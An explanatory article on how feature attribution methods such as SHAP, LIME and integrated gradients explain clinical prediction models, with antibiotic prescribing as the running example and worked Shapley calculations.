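# Showing clinicians which inputs drove a recommendation: feature attribution in clinical decision support, with antibiotic advice as the main example

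## How software arrives at an antibiotic suggestion, and what a clinician may want explained

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice to help them make a decision about a particular patient. Much of it now uses prediction models, which are statistical formulas that are fitted to earlier patients' records and turn facts about a new patient into a probability. Each of those facts, such as age, white blood cell count or the result of a past culture, is called an input, or feature. Feature attribution methods give each input a number, called its contribution, that measures how far it moved the model's output for one patient. Developers often display the largest contributions next to the advice, as reasons for it.

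Antibiotic prescribing is a good example for examining this practice because doctors often have to choose a drug before they know which microbe they are treating, or whether there is one. A drug that kills too few kinds of bacteria can leave a dangerous infection untreated, while one that kills more kinds than necessary exposes the patient to side effects and helps resistant strains spread.

### The decisions

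The first decision is whether to give antibiotics at all. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) guideline panel bases this on how sick the patient is and how likely an infection seems. If sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, is probable, or if the patient may be in septic shock, with dangerously low blood pressure, the panel recommends starting antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, the panel suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient closely. The panel rated the evidence for all these timings as very low certainty.

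A doctor who decides to treat must then pick a drug, usually before the laboratory has grown anything from the patient's samples. This is called empirical treatment, and the hard part is deciding how wide a range of bacteria to cover. The campaign suggests covering a multidrug-resistant organism in patients at high risk of it, and leaving it uncovered in patients at low risk. The two groups are difficult to tell apart at the bedside, and developers have built many prediction models to distinguish them.

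Once the laboratory has identified the microbe and the drugs that stop it, the doctor can narrow the treatment or stop unnecessary drugs. A patient on a drip may also be able to move to tablets. Under the UK Health Security Agency's *National antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch (IVOS) criteria for prompt switch for adults*, hospitals should consider the switch within 48 hours of the first dose and daily after that. The 24 criteria include a temperature between 36 and 38°C for the past day, a working gut and improving symptoms. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026), one in five patients in England stays on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting switching criteria.

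### What the inputs tell a clinician

The white blood cell count is the most familiar input. MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health information site, gives a normal range of 4,500 to 11,000 cells per microlitre and says the test can help to find allergic reactions, inflammation and blood cancers as well as infection. *Automated immature granulocyte count as a specific rule-in marker for bacteremia*, a study of 1,418 emergency patients, reports a count above 12,000 in 90.4% of patients who had bacteria in their blood (bacteraemia) and about 78% of those who did not, so a high count on its own hardly raised the odds of bacteraemia.

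The liver makes C-reactive protein, or CRP, in response to inflammation. Its level reflects how much inflammation there is, but not the cause or the place, according to MedlinePlus' *C-Reactive Protein (CRP) Test*. Surgery and injury raise it too. CRP begins to rise 8 to 12 hours after the trigger and peaks at around 48 hours, according to the review *Advances and Challenges in Pediatric Sepsis Diagnosis*, so a sample from the first hours of an illness can be falsely reassuring. The same review cites an older meta-analysis in which CRP identified 77% of bacterial infections and correctly ruled out 79% of non-bacterial ones. CRP is more useful for following a patient over days, since the level drops quickly once inflammation subsides. Even then, the UK switching criteria caution that steroids or non-infectious inflammation can distort both CRP and the white count, and they allow a switch when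 these are the only markers a patient fails.

Procalcitonin, the precursor of a hormone, tracks bacterial infection somewhat more closely. It generally rises in bacterial infections and may stay lower in many viral ones, though *Procalcitonin-Guided Antimicrobial Therapy* notes that non-infectious inflammation can also affect it. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests leaving it out when deciding whether to start antibiotics, but using it alongside clinical judgement when deciding whether to stop them, if the right length of treatment is unclear. The same procalcitonin value can therefore deserve much more weight later in a patient's treatment than at the start.

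Cultures come closest to an answer, because they can identify the microbe, and susceptibility testing then shows which antibiotics stop it. But results usually arrive two to three days into treatment, and they can miss an infection or falsely suggest one. Blood cultures often miss infections outside the blood. Skin bacteria can also contaminate the sample. *A Simple Bacteremia Score for Predicting Bacteremia in Patients with Suspected Infection* cites contamination in 11.7% of emergency department cultures at one centre, against 2.5% elsewhere in the hospital. Bacteria in urine may be really present but harmless, since some patients carry them for years without being ill.

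The patient's history also changes the probability that an infection is resistant, though it can't show what is growing today. Earlier infection with a resistant organism, or carriage of one, is a recognised risk factor for another resistant infection. So is long use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill competing bacteria and leave the resistant strains behind. The Infectious Diseases Society of America based its 2025 guideline on complicated urinary infections on a stepwise choice of drug. Guideline Central's *2025 IDSA Guideline for Management of Complicated Urinary Tract Infections (cUTI)* (2025) lists the questions the panel considered, which cover severity of illness, past urine cultures, risk factors for resistance, individual considerations and the local table of resistance rates.

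The campaign's panel said that no single biomarker or test should rule sepsis in or out. Doctors combine weak signals, and a prediction model does something similar with arithmetic.

### From a probability to a piece of advice

Most suggestions come from two separate steps. A model estimates the probability of infection, resistance, or a safe switch, and then a rule turns that probability into advice.

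The INSPIRE trials, run in hospitals of the US chain HCA Healthcare, show the two steps clearly. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, one of the broader drugs that hospitals would like to save for resistant organisms. The software looked up the patient's estimated risk of infection with the organisms that the drug was meant to cover, which for cefepime was *Pseudomonas*. The estimates came from models that the team had built on data from 304,584 earlier patients, using more than 50 variables such as age, earlier cultures, antibiotic exposure and admission blood tests. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug and offered a one-click switch to ceftriaxone, which the doctor could refuse.

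The 10% did not come from the model. An expert panel recommended it. It expresses how much risk of undertreatment doctors should accept in exchange for sparing broad drugs, and no amount of patient data can supply that figure. Compared with routine practice, the hospitals with prompts cut extended-spectrum treatment in the first three days by 17.4%, without a significant change in length of stay or time to intensive care. (The package included education and feedback for doctors, so the prompts can't take all the credit.)

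Contributions explain only the first step, the risk estimate. Two patients with estimated risks of 9% and 11% may have almost identical contributions, yet the prompt appears for only one of them because the threshold is 10%. This matters when patients are fragile, as many with cancer are. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 36,861 cancer patients in the four INSPIRE trials and found reductions of 17% to 27% under the same 10% threshold. Doctors could override the prompt for any reason, including neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells that fight bacteria. A doctor who thinks 9% is too much risk for such a patient disagrees with the panel's threshold rather than the model's estimate, and a list of inputs doesn't address that disagreement.

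A system can also divide the work between the two steps differently. Ross and colleagues forecast a patient's vital signs and then compare the forecast with published switching guidelines. They chose this design because a model that learns from doctors' past decisions also learns the delays and inconsistencies in them. It therefore matters what the probability refers to, because "this patient is ready for tablets" and "a doctor here would have switched this patient" are different predictions, even though the same inputs can drive both.

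### MYCIN and its list of rules

Programs that explain their antibiotic advice have existed since the 1970s, when Stanford researchers developed MYCIN to help select drugs for patients with bacteraemia or meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the researchers had collected from experts. Under one rule, if an organism was Gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that it was *Neisseria*. The rules used a library of only 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule in readable form.

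*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and the facts it already has: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY explains why the category is needed. The HOW command shows where a fact came from. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites Rule 27; for the Gram stain, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

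MYCIN could explain its advice without a theory of explanation because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which rules failed and why. Its explanation commands displayed this record, so a doctor could also ask why the program had ruled something out. The explanations were faithful, meaning they correctly reported what the output had depended on, because the rules on the screen were the rules the program had run.

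In MYCIN's early versions, the commands could explain the diagnosis much better than the treatment, because ordinary program code chose the drug. William Clancey, one of the chapter's authors, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules were compressed versions of deeper knowledge about disease. A doctor who read a printed rule could see that MYCIN linked two findings, but not the medical reason for the link.

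A statistical model usually has no such list to read back, because nobody wrote its steps down as reasons. Fitting the model to data produces a large set of numerical weights or branching points, and most of the inputs can play some part in every prediction. Decision trees, which INSPIRE used, are one exception. They sort patients through a series of splits, and a person can follow one patient's path down a single tree much as MYCIN's users followed its rules. But each split exists because it separated patients well in the data, and no expert vouched for it. Many models also combine hundreds of trees, which produces too many paths for anyone to read on a ward round.

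### What a clinician may be asking

Software that can't list the reasons for its estimate can instead show how much each input contributed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts one patient's risk of a resistant infection at 22%, compared with an average of 8% among a reference group of patients. The display might add 11 points for an earlier resistant culture and 5 for a recent hospital stay, then subtract 2 for the patient's age, which accounts for the 14-point difference. The most common way to divide the difference among the inputs uses the Shapley value, from game theory. It is less clear whether doctors want these explanations. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* describes an experiment on switching patients to antibiotic tablets, in which 42 UK clinicians opened the available explanations in only 9% of cases.

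This explains one case, whereas an explanation of a whole model describes which inputs matter across all patients. The two can differ sharply. An input that has little effect on average, because few patients have it, may decide the result for a patient who does. MYCIN's designers similarly distinguished questions about a particular consultation from questions about the rules in general.

"Why this drug?" can mean at least three things, and interviews with intensive care doctors in Germany include hints of all three. Düvel (2025), in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, showed 19 doctors a pilot system's suggestions for five real patients. The system proposed a first drug, then a possible correction once the culture results were available.

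The doctor may want to know **what the model used**. One doctor found the procalcitonin result missing and had to piece together signs of infection from other values. Some models fill such a gap with an estimated (imputed) value, so a contribution can be based on a number that nobody measured. The software contains the answers to questions like these, and contributions address them directly if they are faithful to the model.

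The doctor may instead want to know **whether the advice is medically right**. Another participant saw the system suggest piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum combination, for *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. This doctor agreed that the suggestion "reflects the reality" of prescribing but called it "an absolute no-go". The doctor could judge it from knowledge of the disease and the drug, which a list of the system's inputs, however accurate, would not contain.

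The remaining question is **whether to rely on the advice for this patient**, which depends on how often the model is right about similar patients and what information it lacks. The KINBIOTICS pilot was not yet accurate enough to use, as the researchers told the participants, and for one patient 16 of the 19 doctors rejected its first suggestion. More experienced doctors were more confident in accepting or rejecting the advice, which leaves less experienced doctors more dependent on what the screen shows. The INSPIRE models drew only on records from HCA's system. If a patient's resistant infections were all treated elsewhere, the record holds no resistant culture, and a display of contributions could misleadingly list that absence as a reason for low risk.

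## How a contribution is calculated

### Models that only add

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose such a model estimates the risk of a resistant infection, and adds 0.01, or one percentage point, for every thousand white cells per microlitre of blood. The white count's contribution is measured from the average count, because a doctor would rather know how this patient differs from other patients. If the average is 7 thousand and the patient's count is 11.5 thousand, the patient is 4.5 thousand above average, and the white count contributes 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045. Multiplying 0.01 by the full 11.5 would give 0.115, which compares the patient with someone who has no white cells at all.

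The general rule is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, $\beta_i$ is its coefficient, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the average value in the reference population, meaning the patients who serve as the comparison. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk in that population.

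*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to avoid comparing with zero. Its example is a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the developer codes "male" as 0, but contributes −10 if the developer codes it as 1, even though both versions of the model make identical predictions. The contribution is the same under either coding when it is measured from the average.

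A linear model gives a past resistant culture the same weight whether or not the patient has just taken antibiotics. In decision trees and neural networks, the effect of the culture can depend on recent antibiotic use, in which case there is no single coefficient to multiply by the input's value.

### Three inputs, six orders

Take an invented patient with a raised white count (W), a past resistant culture (C) and recent antibiotics (R). A model predicts the risk that the infection will resist the first-choice drug. Its output depends on which of the three facts it has:

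| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| W | 0.26 |
| C | 0.50 |
| R | 0.30 |
| W and C | 0.56 |
| W and R | 0.36 |
| C and R | 0.70 |
| W, C and R | 0.76 |

The three facts together raise the risk by 0.56. How much of that is due to the past culture depends on the order in which the facts are added, and there is no reason to prefer one order over another. If the culture is added first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50, an increase of 0.30. If it is added after the antibiotics, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.70, an increase of 0.40.

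Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem in game theory in 1953, for players who win something together and have to divide it. In his solution, each player's share is the amount that player adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

| Order | W adds | C adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, C, R | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| W, R, C | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C, W, R | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
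| C, R, W | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| R, W, C | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| R, C, W | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.06** | **0.35** | **0.15** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.56. The usual formula gets the same answer by going through groups of inputs instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

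$F$ is the full set of $n$ inputs. $S$ is any group that leaves out input $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it. $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the inputs in $S$, so the square bracket holds what input $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, the inputs after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, and there are $n!$ orders altogether. For the past culture, the groups are the empty one, W, R, and W with R, in that order:

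$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) = 0.35$$

The white count adds 0.06 regardless of which other inputs the model has. The effects of the culture and the antibiotics depend on each other. Alone, the culture adds 0.30 and the antibiotics add 0.10, which would take the risk to 0.60 if their effects simply added, but the model gives 0.70 with both. The extra 0.10 is credited to whichever of the two is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 0.05. The culture's contribution is therefore 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the antibiotics' is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The extra is split equally even though the culture alone has three times the effect of the antibiotics alone.

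Without the information about antibiotics, the estimate would have been 0.56, because adding it last raises the estimate by 0.20. A doctor might wrongly subtract the 0.15 contribution instead and get 0.61. The 0.15 is an average over situations, and in this case it doesn't match the antibiotics' effect in any of them.

### Why this division and no other

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in their survey of these methods:

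- The contributions add up to the whole difference between the starting value and the patient's prediction.
- Two inputs that add the same amount in every situation get equal contributions.
- An input that never adds anything gets zero.
- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each contribution is the sum of that input's contributions in those two models.

The invented case shows why the rule is unique. Any table of outputs like the one above can be split into pieces, each of which appears only when every member of a particular group of inputs is known. This table has four pieces: 0.06 that comes with W, 0.30 that comes with C, 0.10 that comes with R, and 0.10 that needs both C and R. W adds nothing to the last piece, so it must get zero. C and R are interchangeable in that piece and their shares must total 0.10, so each must get 0.05. The fourth property requires adding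 up each input's shares across the pieces, so the only possible contributions are 0.06 for W, 0.35 for C and 0.15 for R.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this result. They used a slightly different list of properties, including consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are included, that input's contribution can't go down. Any additive method whose contributions differ from the Shapley values must either break this rule or produce contributions that don't sum to the prediction.

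That is a strong argument for the division, but it depends on having the table of eight outputs, which a trained model doesn't come with.

### Filling in the hidden inputs

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so to find the output for "past culture only", the software has to fill in values for the white count and the antibiotic history. Commonly, it takes a sample of reference patients, replaces each one's culture history with this patient's, and leaves their white counts and antibiotic histories unchanged. It then runs the model on these altered records and averages the results. If it replaces nothing, it gets the population's average output, which is the 0.20 at the top of the table.

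This procedure produces interventional contributions. Conditional contributions are calculated by filling the gaps with values typical of patients who share the known inputs, and the two versions can disagree when inputs are correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but suggested treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation practical. Conditional contributions are hard to calculate because it is difficult to find patients who match on the known inputs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one known input is a height of 5.879 feet, and the only exact match in the data may be the person whose prediction needs explaining.

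The reference population also determines what counts as high or low. With an average white count of 7, the patient's 11.5 contributed +0.045. If the developer had instead used patients with suspected sepsis, whose average was 14, the contribution would be 0.01 × (11.5 − 14) = −0.025, and the same white count would be shown as lowering the risk. The prediction would be unchanged, because the starting value would be 0.07 higher and the contribution 0.07 lower. Both signs are correct, since 11.5 is above the first group's average and below the second's.

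The choice of baseline can also move credit from one input to another. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. Each input contributes one half if the baseline sets both to 0, but the second contributes everything if the baseline sets the first to 1 and the second to 0. The first baseline could be a patient with neither a resistant culture nor recent antibiotics, and the second a patient with the culture but not the antibiotics.

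A narrow reference population can be useful if it matches the question. Chen and colleagues suggest that a doctor could compare an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men, so that the explanation leaves out much of the effect of his age and sex. In the SHAP software, the reference population can depend on which data set the developer passes in with the model. If two hospitals each used their own patients as the reference, the same model could show the same patient's white count raising the prediction at one hospital and lowering it at the other.

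### Exact calculation for trees, sampling for other models

An exact calculation needs one model output for every subset of the inputs. That means eight outputs for three inputs, just over a million for twenty, and over a quadrillion for the INSPIRE models, which have more than 50 variables. Each output is itself an average over many reference patients. Software therefore needs a shortcut, and the best shortcuts use the structure of the model.

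For decision trees, the shortcut is an algorithm called TreeSHAP. Each path through a tree's splits ends in a prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes how to run a tree with some inputs hidden. The algorithm follows the patient's branch when the input at a split is known. When the input is hidden, it goes down both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training patients who went each way. Suppose a patient is already on the "past resistant culture" branch, and the next split is on recent antibiotics. The risk is 0.70 for patients who had recent antibiotics and 0.45 for those who didn't, and one in five training patients at that split had them. With the antibiotics input hidden, the output is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50.

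Doing this separately for every group of inputs would still take far too long. TreeSHAP can process all the groups together because a leaf's prediction depends only on the inputs along the path to it, usually a small fraction of the total. It keeps running totals for groups of each size as it moves down the tree. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents a faster version, whose running time grows with the depth instead of its square.

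The fourth Shapley property is useful when a model adds up the outputs of many trees, because the software can explain each tree separately and add up the results. Contributions from an older technique, the Saabas method, also added up to the prediction, but *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that the method broke the consistency rule. With that method, a developer could change a model to rely more on an input and see that input's contribution shrink.

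Whether TreeSHAP is exact, as people often describe it, depends on the version. The interventional version uses a set of reference patients, and Chen and colleagues confirm that it calculates interventional contributions exactly. The path-dependent version is meant to give conditional contributions, but it uses the branch averages, which only approximate the conditional averages. Its results are the same every time but can still be some way from the true conditional contributions.

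For other kinds of model, the software can generally estimate Shapley values by random sampling. It shuffles the inputs, reveals them one at a time, records each jump in the output, and repeats this with new orders. Each input's average jump approaches its Shapley value. In the invented case, the past culture's jump is 0.30 or 0.40 with equal probability, so 25 random orders would give its contribution with a typical error of about 0.01, and 100 orders would reduce that to 0.005. Real models have many more inputs and more complicated interactions, so the errors can be larger. Because the orders are random, a second run on the same patient can give slightly different numbers.

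### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to one patient's, so LIME fits a simple model there to approximate it. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

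To list the inputs that drove a recommendation, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case by switching inputs off at random, and runs the original model on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real case. It then selects a limited number of inputs, to keep the list short, and fits a linear model to the weighted results, whose coefficients are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the inside of the original model. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

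LIME's coefficients depend heavily on which altered copies of the patient count as nearby. In the invented case, we can assume that "switched off" means "hidden" and that LIME uses the same eight outputs. With a very narrow neighbourhood, only the copies with a single input switched off carry much weight. LIME then gives the white count 0.06, the culture 0.40 and the antibiotics 0.20, which total 0.66, although the actual difference is 0.56. If all eight combinations count equally, the coefficients are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.15. These match the Shapley values because no more than two inputs interact here, but the fitted line still predicts 0.735 for this patient, while the model's output is 0.76.

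Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this kind of fit return the Shapley values for any number of inputs. The weights are largest for very small and very large groups, and they force the fit to match the model exactly when all the inputs are known and when none are. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, is a popular way to estimate Shapley values for models that have no faster algorithm. Chen and colleagues compared it with other sampling methods on three data sets. A refined version of KernelSHAP got close to the true values fastest on the data sets with 10 and 79 inputs, but methods that concentrate their sampling on the most variable inputs did better on the one with 280.

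LIME assumes that a straight line fits the model well enough around this patient. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that this can fail if the model bends sharply even close to the case. It recommends reporting how well the line fits the sampled copies, which the software can measure. A doctor who sees only the coefficients can't tell how good the fit is.

### Integrated gradients

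One method for neural networks uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Software can calculate it with little computation, but the gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. If a model's predicted risk rises with C-reactive protein up to 100 mg/L and then levels off, the gradient for a patient at 200 mg/L is zero. An explanation based on that gradient would assign no contribution to C-reactive protein, even though the result raised the predicted risk considerably.

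Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline to the patient. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model, $x$ is the patient and $x'$ is the baseline, a single set of input values. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. The software stops at 20 to 300 points along the way, calculates the slope at each, averages them and multiplies by the distance that the input has travelled. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

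The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly almost everywhere and has informative slopes. It doesn't work for decision trees, because their output is flat except where it jumps. The method also needs a sensible baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures, but there is no equally natural "blank" patient. Finally, the method assumes that the model behaves reasonably along the straight line from the baseline to the patient, which may pass through patients who could not exist. For example, if the baseline has no past resistant culture (0) and the patient has one (1), the model receives a value of 0.5 halfway along the line.

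Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same model and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assign the entire result to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, so changing the other has no effect. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

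### Reading the chart

The results of most of these methods are shown as bars. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide, a waterfall chart starts at the bottom with the average output for the reference population. Each row then moves the total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, until the top row reaches the prediction for this patient. Grey text beside each input's name shows the patient's value.

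The chart puts the largest contributions at the top. For the invented patient, it would start at 0.20, then rise by 0.06 for the white count to 0.26, by 0.15 for the antibiotics to 0.41, and by 0.35 for the past culture to 0.76. The model's estimate from the white count and antibiotics was 0.36, so 0.41 is not the risk it estimated before the culture result was known. Only the first and last values on the chart are outputs of the model, and the values in between depend on the order in which the software stacked the bars.

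By default, SHAP shows ten rows and combines the smallest contributions into one of them. A model with 50 inputs therefore gets nine named bars and one bar for the other 41. The combined bar is worth checking because many small contributions can add up to a large one, and large contributions in opposite directions can nearly cancel.

A bar chart can show the same contributions side by side from zero, but papers often use bar charts to show the average size of each input's contribution across all patients, with the signs removed. Such a chart explains the whole model, so a long bar doesn't show whether the input raised or lowered a particular patient's risk. Colour can also mislead, because red means different things in different charts. In a waterfall chart, it means that the input pushed the output up, but in the dot plots that *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser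 Comorbidity Groups* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses to summarise its sepsis models, it means that the patient's value was high. A red dot on the left of these plots is therefore a high value that lowered the output.

The charts also look equally convincing whether or not the prediction came true. *Towards clinically interpretable machine learning in emergency surgery* shows waterfall charts for four patients with abdominal pain. One patient, who had appendicitis and went on to have urgent surgery, was given a high probability of needing it, mainly because of high C-reactive protein, high bilirubin and guarding (tensing of the abdominal muscles on examination). Another, with a liver abscess and sepsis, was also given a high probability because of abnormal blood tests and signs of infection, but didn't have surgery.

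### Percentage points and log-odds

The contributions so far have been in units of probability, where +0.35 means 35 percentage points. Many charts use log-odds instead. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 0.20 has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 in this example. A risk of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, and higher risks have positive log-odds.

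Logistic regression and many tree ensembles add up a score in log-odds, then convert it to a probability. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree program, the SHAP software explains the log-odds by default. If a patient's predicted risk starts at 20%, a bar marked +0.35 therefore represents an increase to about 26%, not 55%.

The size of the step also depends on where it starts, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out for logistic and similar models. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 2% risk to about 5%, but a 50% risk to 73%. Conversely, the white count in the invented case always adds 6 percentage points, which is 0.34 in log-odds when the risk was 20% and 0.24 when it was 50%. Two inputs can therefore have independent effects on one scale and interact on the other, and an interaction changes how the Shapley formula divides the credit. *Explaining a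 Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes a case where the ranking of the most important inputs changes with the scale.

Converting a finished chart from one scale to the other is not straightforward either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on loan decisions, notes that the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. For example, if two reference patients have risks of 2% and 38%, their average risk is 20%, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 10%. The starting value of a log-odds chart, once converted to a probability, is therefore usually not the average risk of the reference population.

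Clinical papers vary in how carefully they report the scale of contributions. *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection*, a study of wounds that don't heal, states that it calculated contributions in log-odds and converted them when readers needed probabilities. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, on kidney injury in sepsis, also reports its values in log-odds, but the caption to its waterfall charts calls the starting value the "mean predicted risk".

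Subtracting all the contributions from the prediction should give the starting value, so a reader can partly check the reported numbers. *Combined predictive value of dose, MODS, and NLR for lethal risk*, a study of poisoning with the weedkiller diquat, reports contributions on the probability scale for two patients. For one who died, the predicted risk was 0.666 and the contributions were 0.419, 0.131 and 0.115, which gives a starting value of 0.001. For one who survived, the predicted risk was 0.000 and the contributions were −0.140, −0.072 and −0.030, which gives a starting value of 0.242. The starting value should be the same for both patients if the model and reference population are the same, so either the reference changed or some of the numbers are wrong.

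## What contributions can and cannot justify in principle

Even when calculated exactly, a contribution is only an average of how far an input moved the output from a chosen starting point. Whether it justifies a doctor's conclusion depends on what that conclusion is, and theorists disagree about several of the obvious ones.

### Two inputs that rise together

Neutrophils, the white cells that fight most bacteria, usually make up more than half of the white cell count, so the two counts tend to rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and a model of infection risk uses only the neutrophil count, adding 0.10 for each standard deviation (a measure of spread among patients) above average. If a patient is two standard deviations above average on both counts, the model puts their risk 0.20 above average.

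Interventional contributions assign all 0.20 to the neutrophil count. When the software hides that count, it substitutes other patients' neutrophil counts regardless of this patient's white count, so revealing the white count never changes the output.

Conditional contributions give the white count some of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Patients whose white count is two standard deviations high have neutrophil counts that are, on average, about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations high. Revealing the white count first therefore raises the expected output by 0.16, and revealing the neutrophil count then adds 0.04. In the opposite order, the neutrophil count adds 0.20 and the white count adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives contributions of 0.12 for the neutrophil count and 0.08 for the white count.

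Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against the second answer. They distinguish the patient's true white count from the number in the model's input field. Overwriting that number changes neither the patient's neutrophils nor the neutrophil field. They argue that an explanation of the model should imitate this overwriting by filling in hidden inputs without regard to the known ones. In their extreme case, two yes/no inputs always agree and the model copies the first. Conditional contributions give the second input half the credit, although changing it would not alter the output.

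In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that the right version depends on the question, and they tried both on two problems. The first was a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they reset the inputs to their averages one at a time, starting with the largest contribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave some of the credit to inputs that had little effect on the model's prediction.

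The second problem was to find the genes that determine how leukaemia responds to a drug. The team took real gene measurements from patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the right answer. Their model kept only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional contributions recovered more of the 40, since they passed some credit to genes that the model had dropped. (A model that spread its weight over correlated genes did about as well with interventional contributions, and took seconds to fit instead of six hours.)

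Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most purposes, because most explanations are meant to explain the model. A white count bar of 0.08 would mislead a doctor who wants to know what the software used. An auditor might still prefer the conditional version, which can show that a model tracks ethnicity through other inputs even when ethnicity is not an input itself.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. The interventional version runs the model on patients who can't exist. For example, it could combine this patient's high neutrophil count with another patient's low white count, although the white count includes the neutrophils. This is harmless if the model ignores the white count. But a model that uses both counts was never trained on such patients,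 so its outputs for them are arbitrary, and the average still includes them. Sarpong and Commey say that Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected interventional contributions for risk management because these can become implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated.

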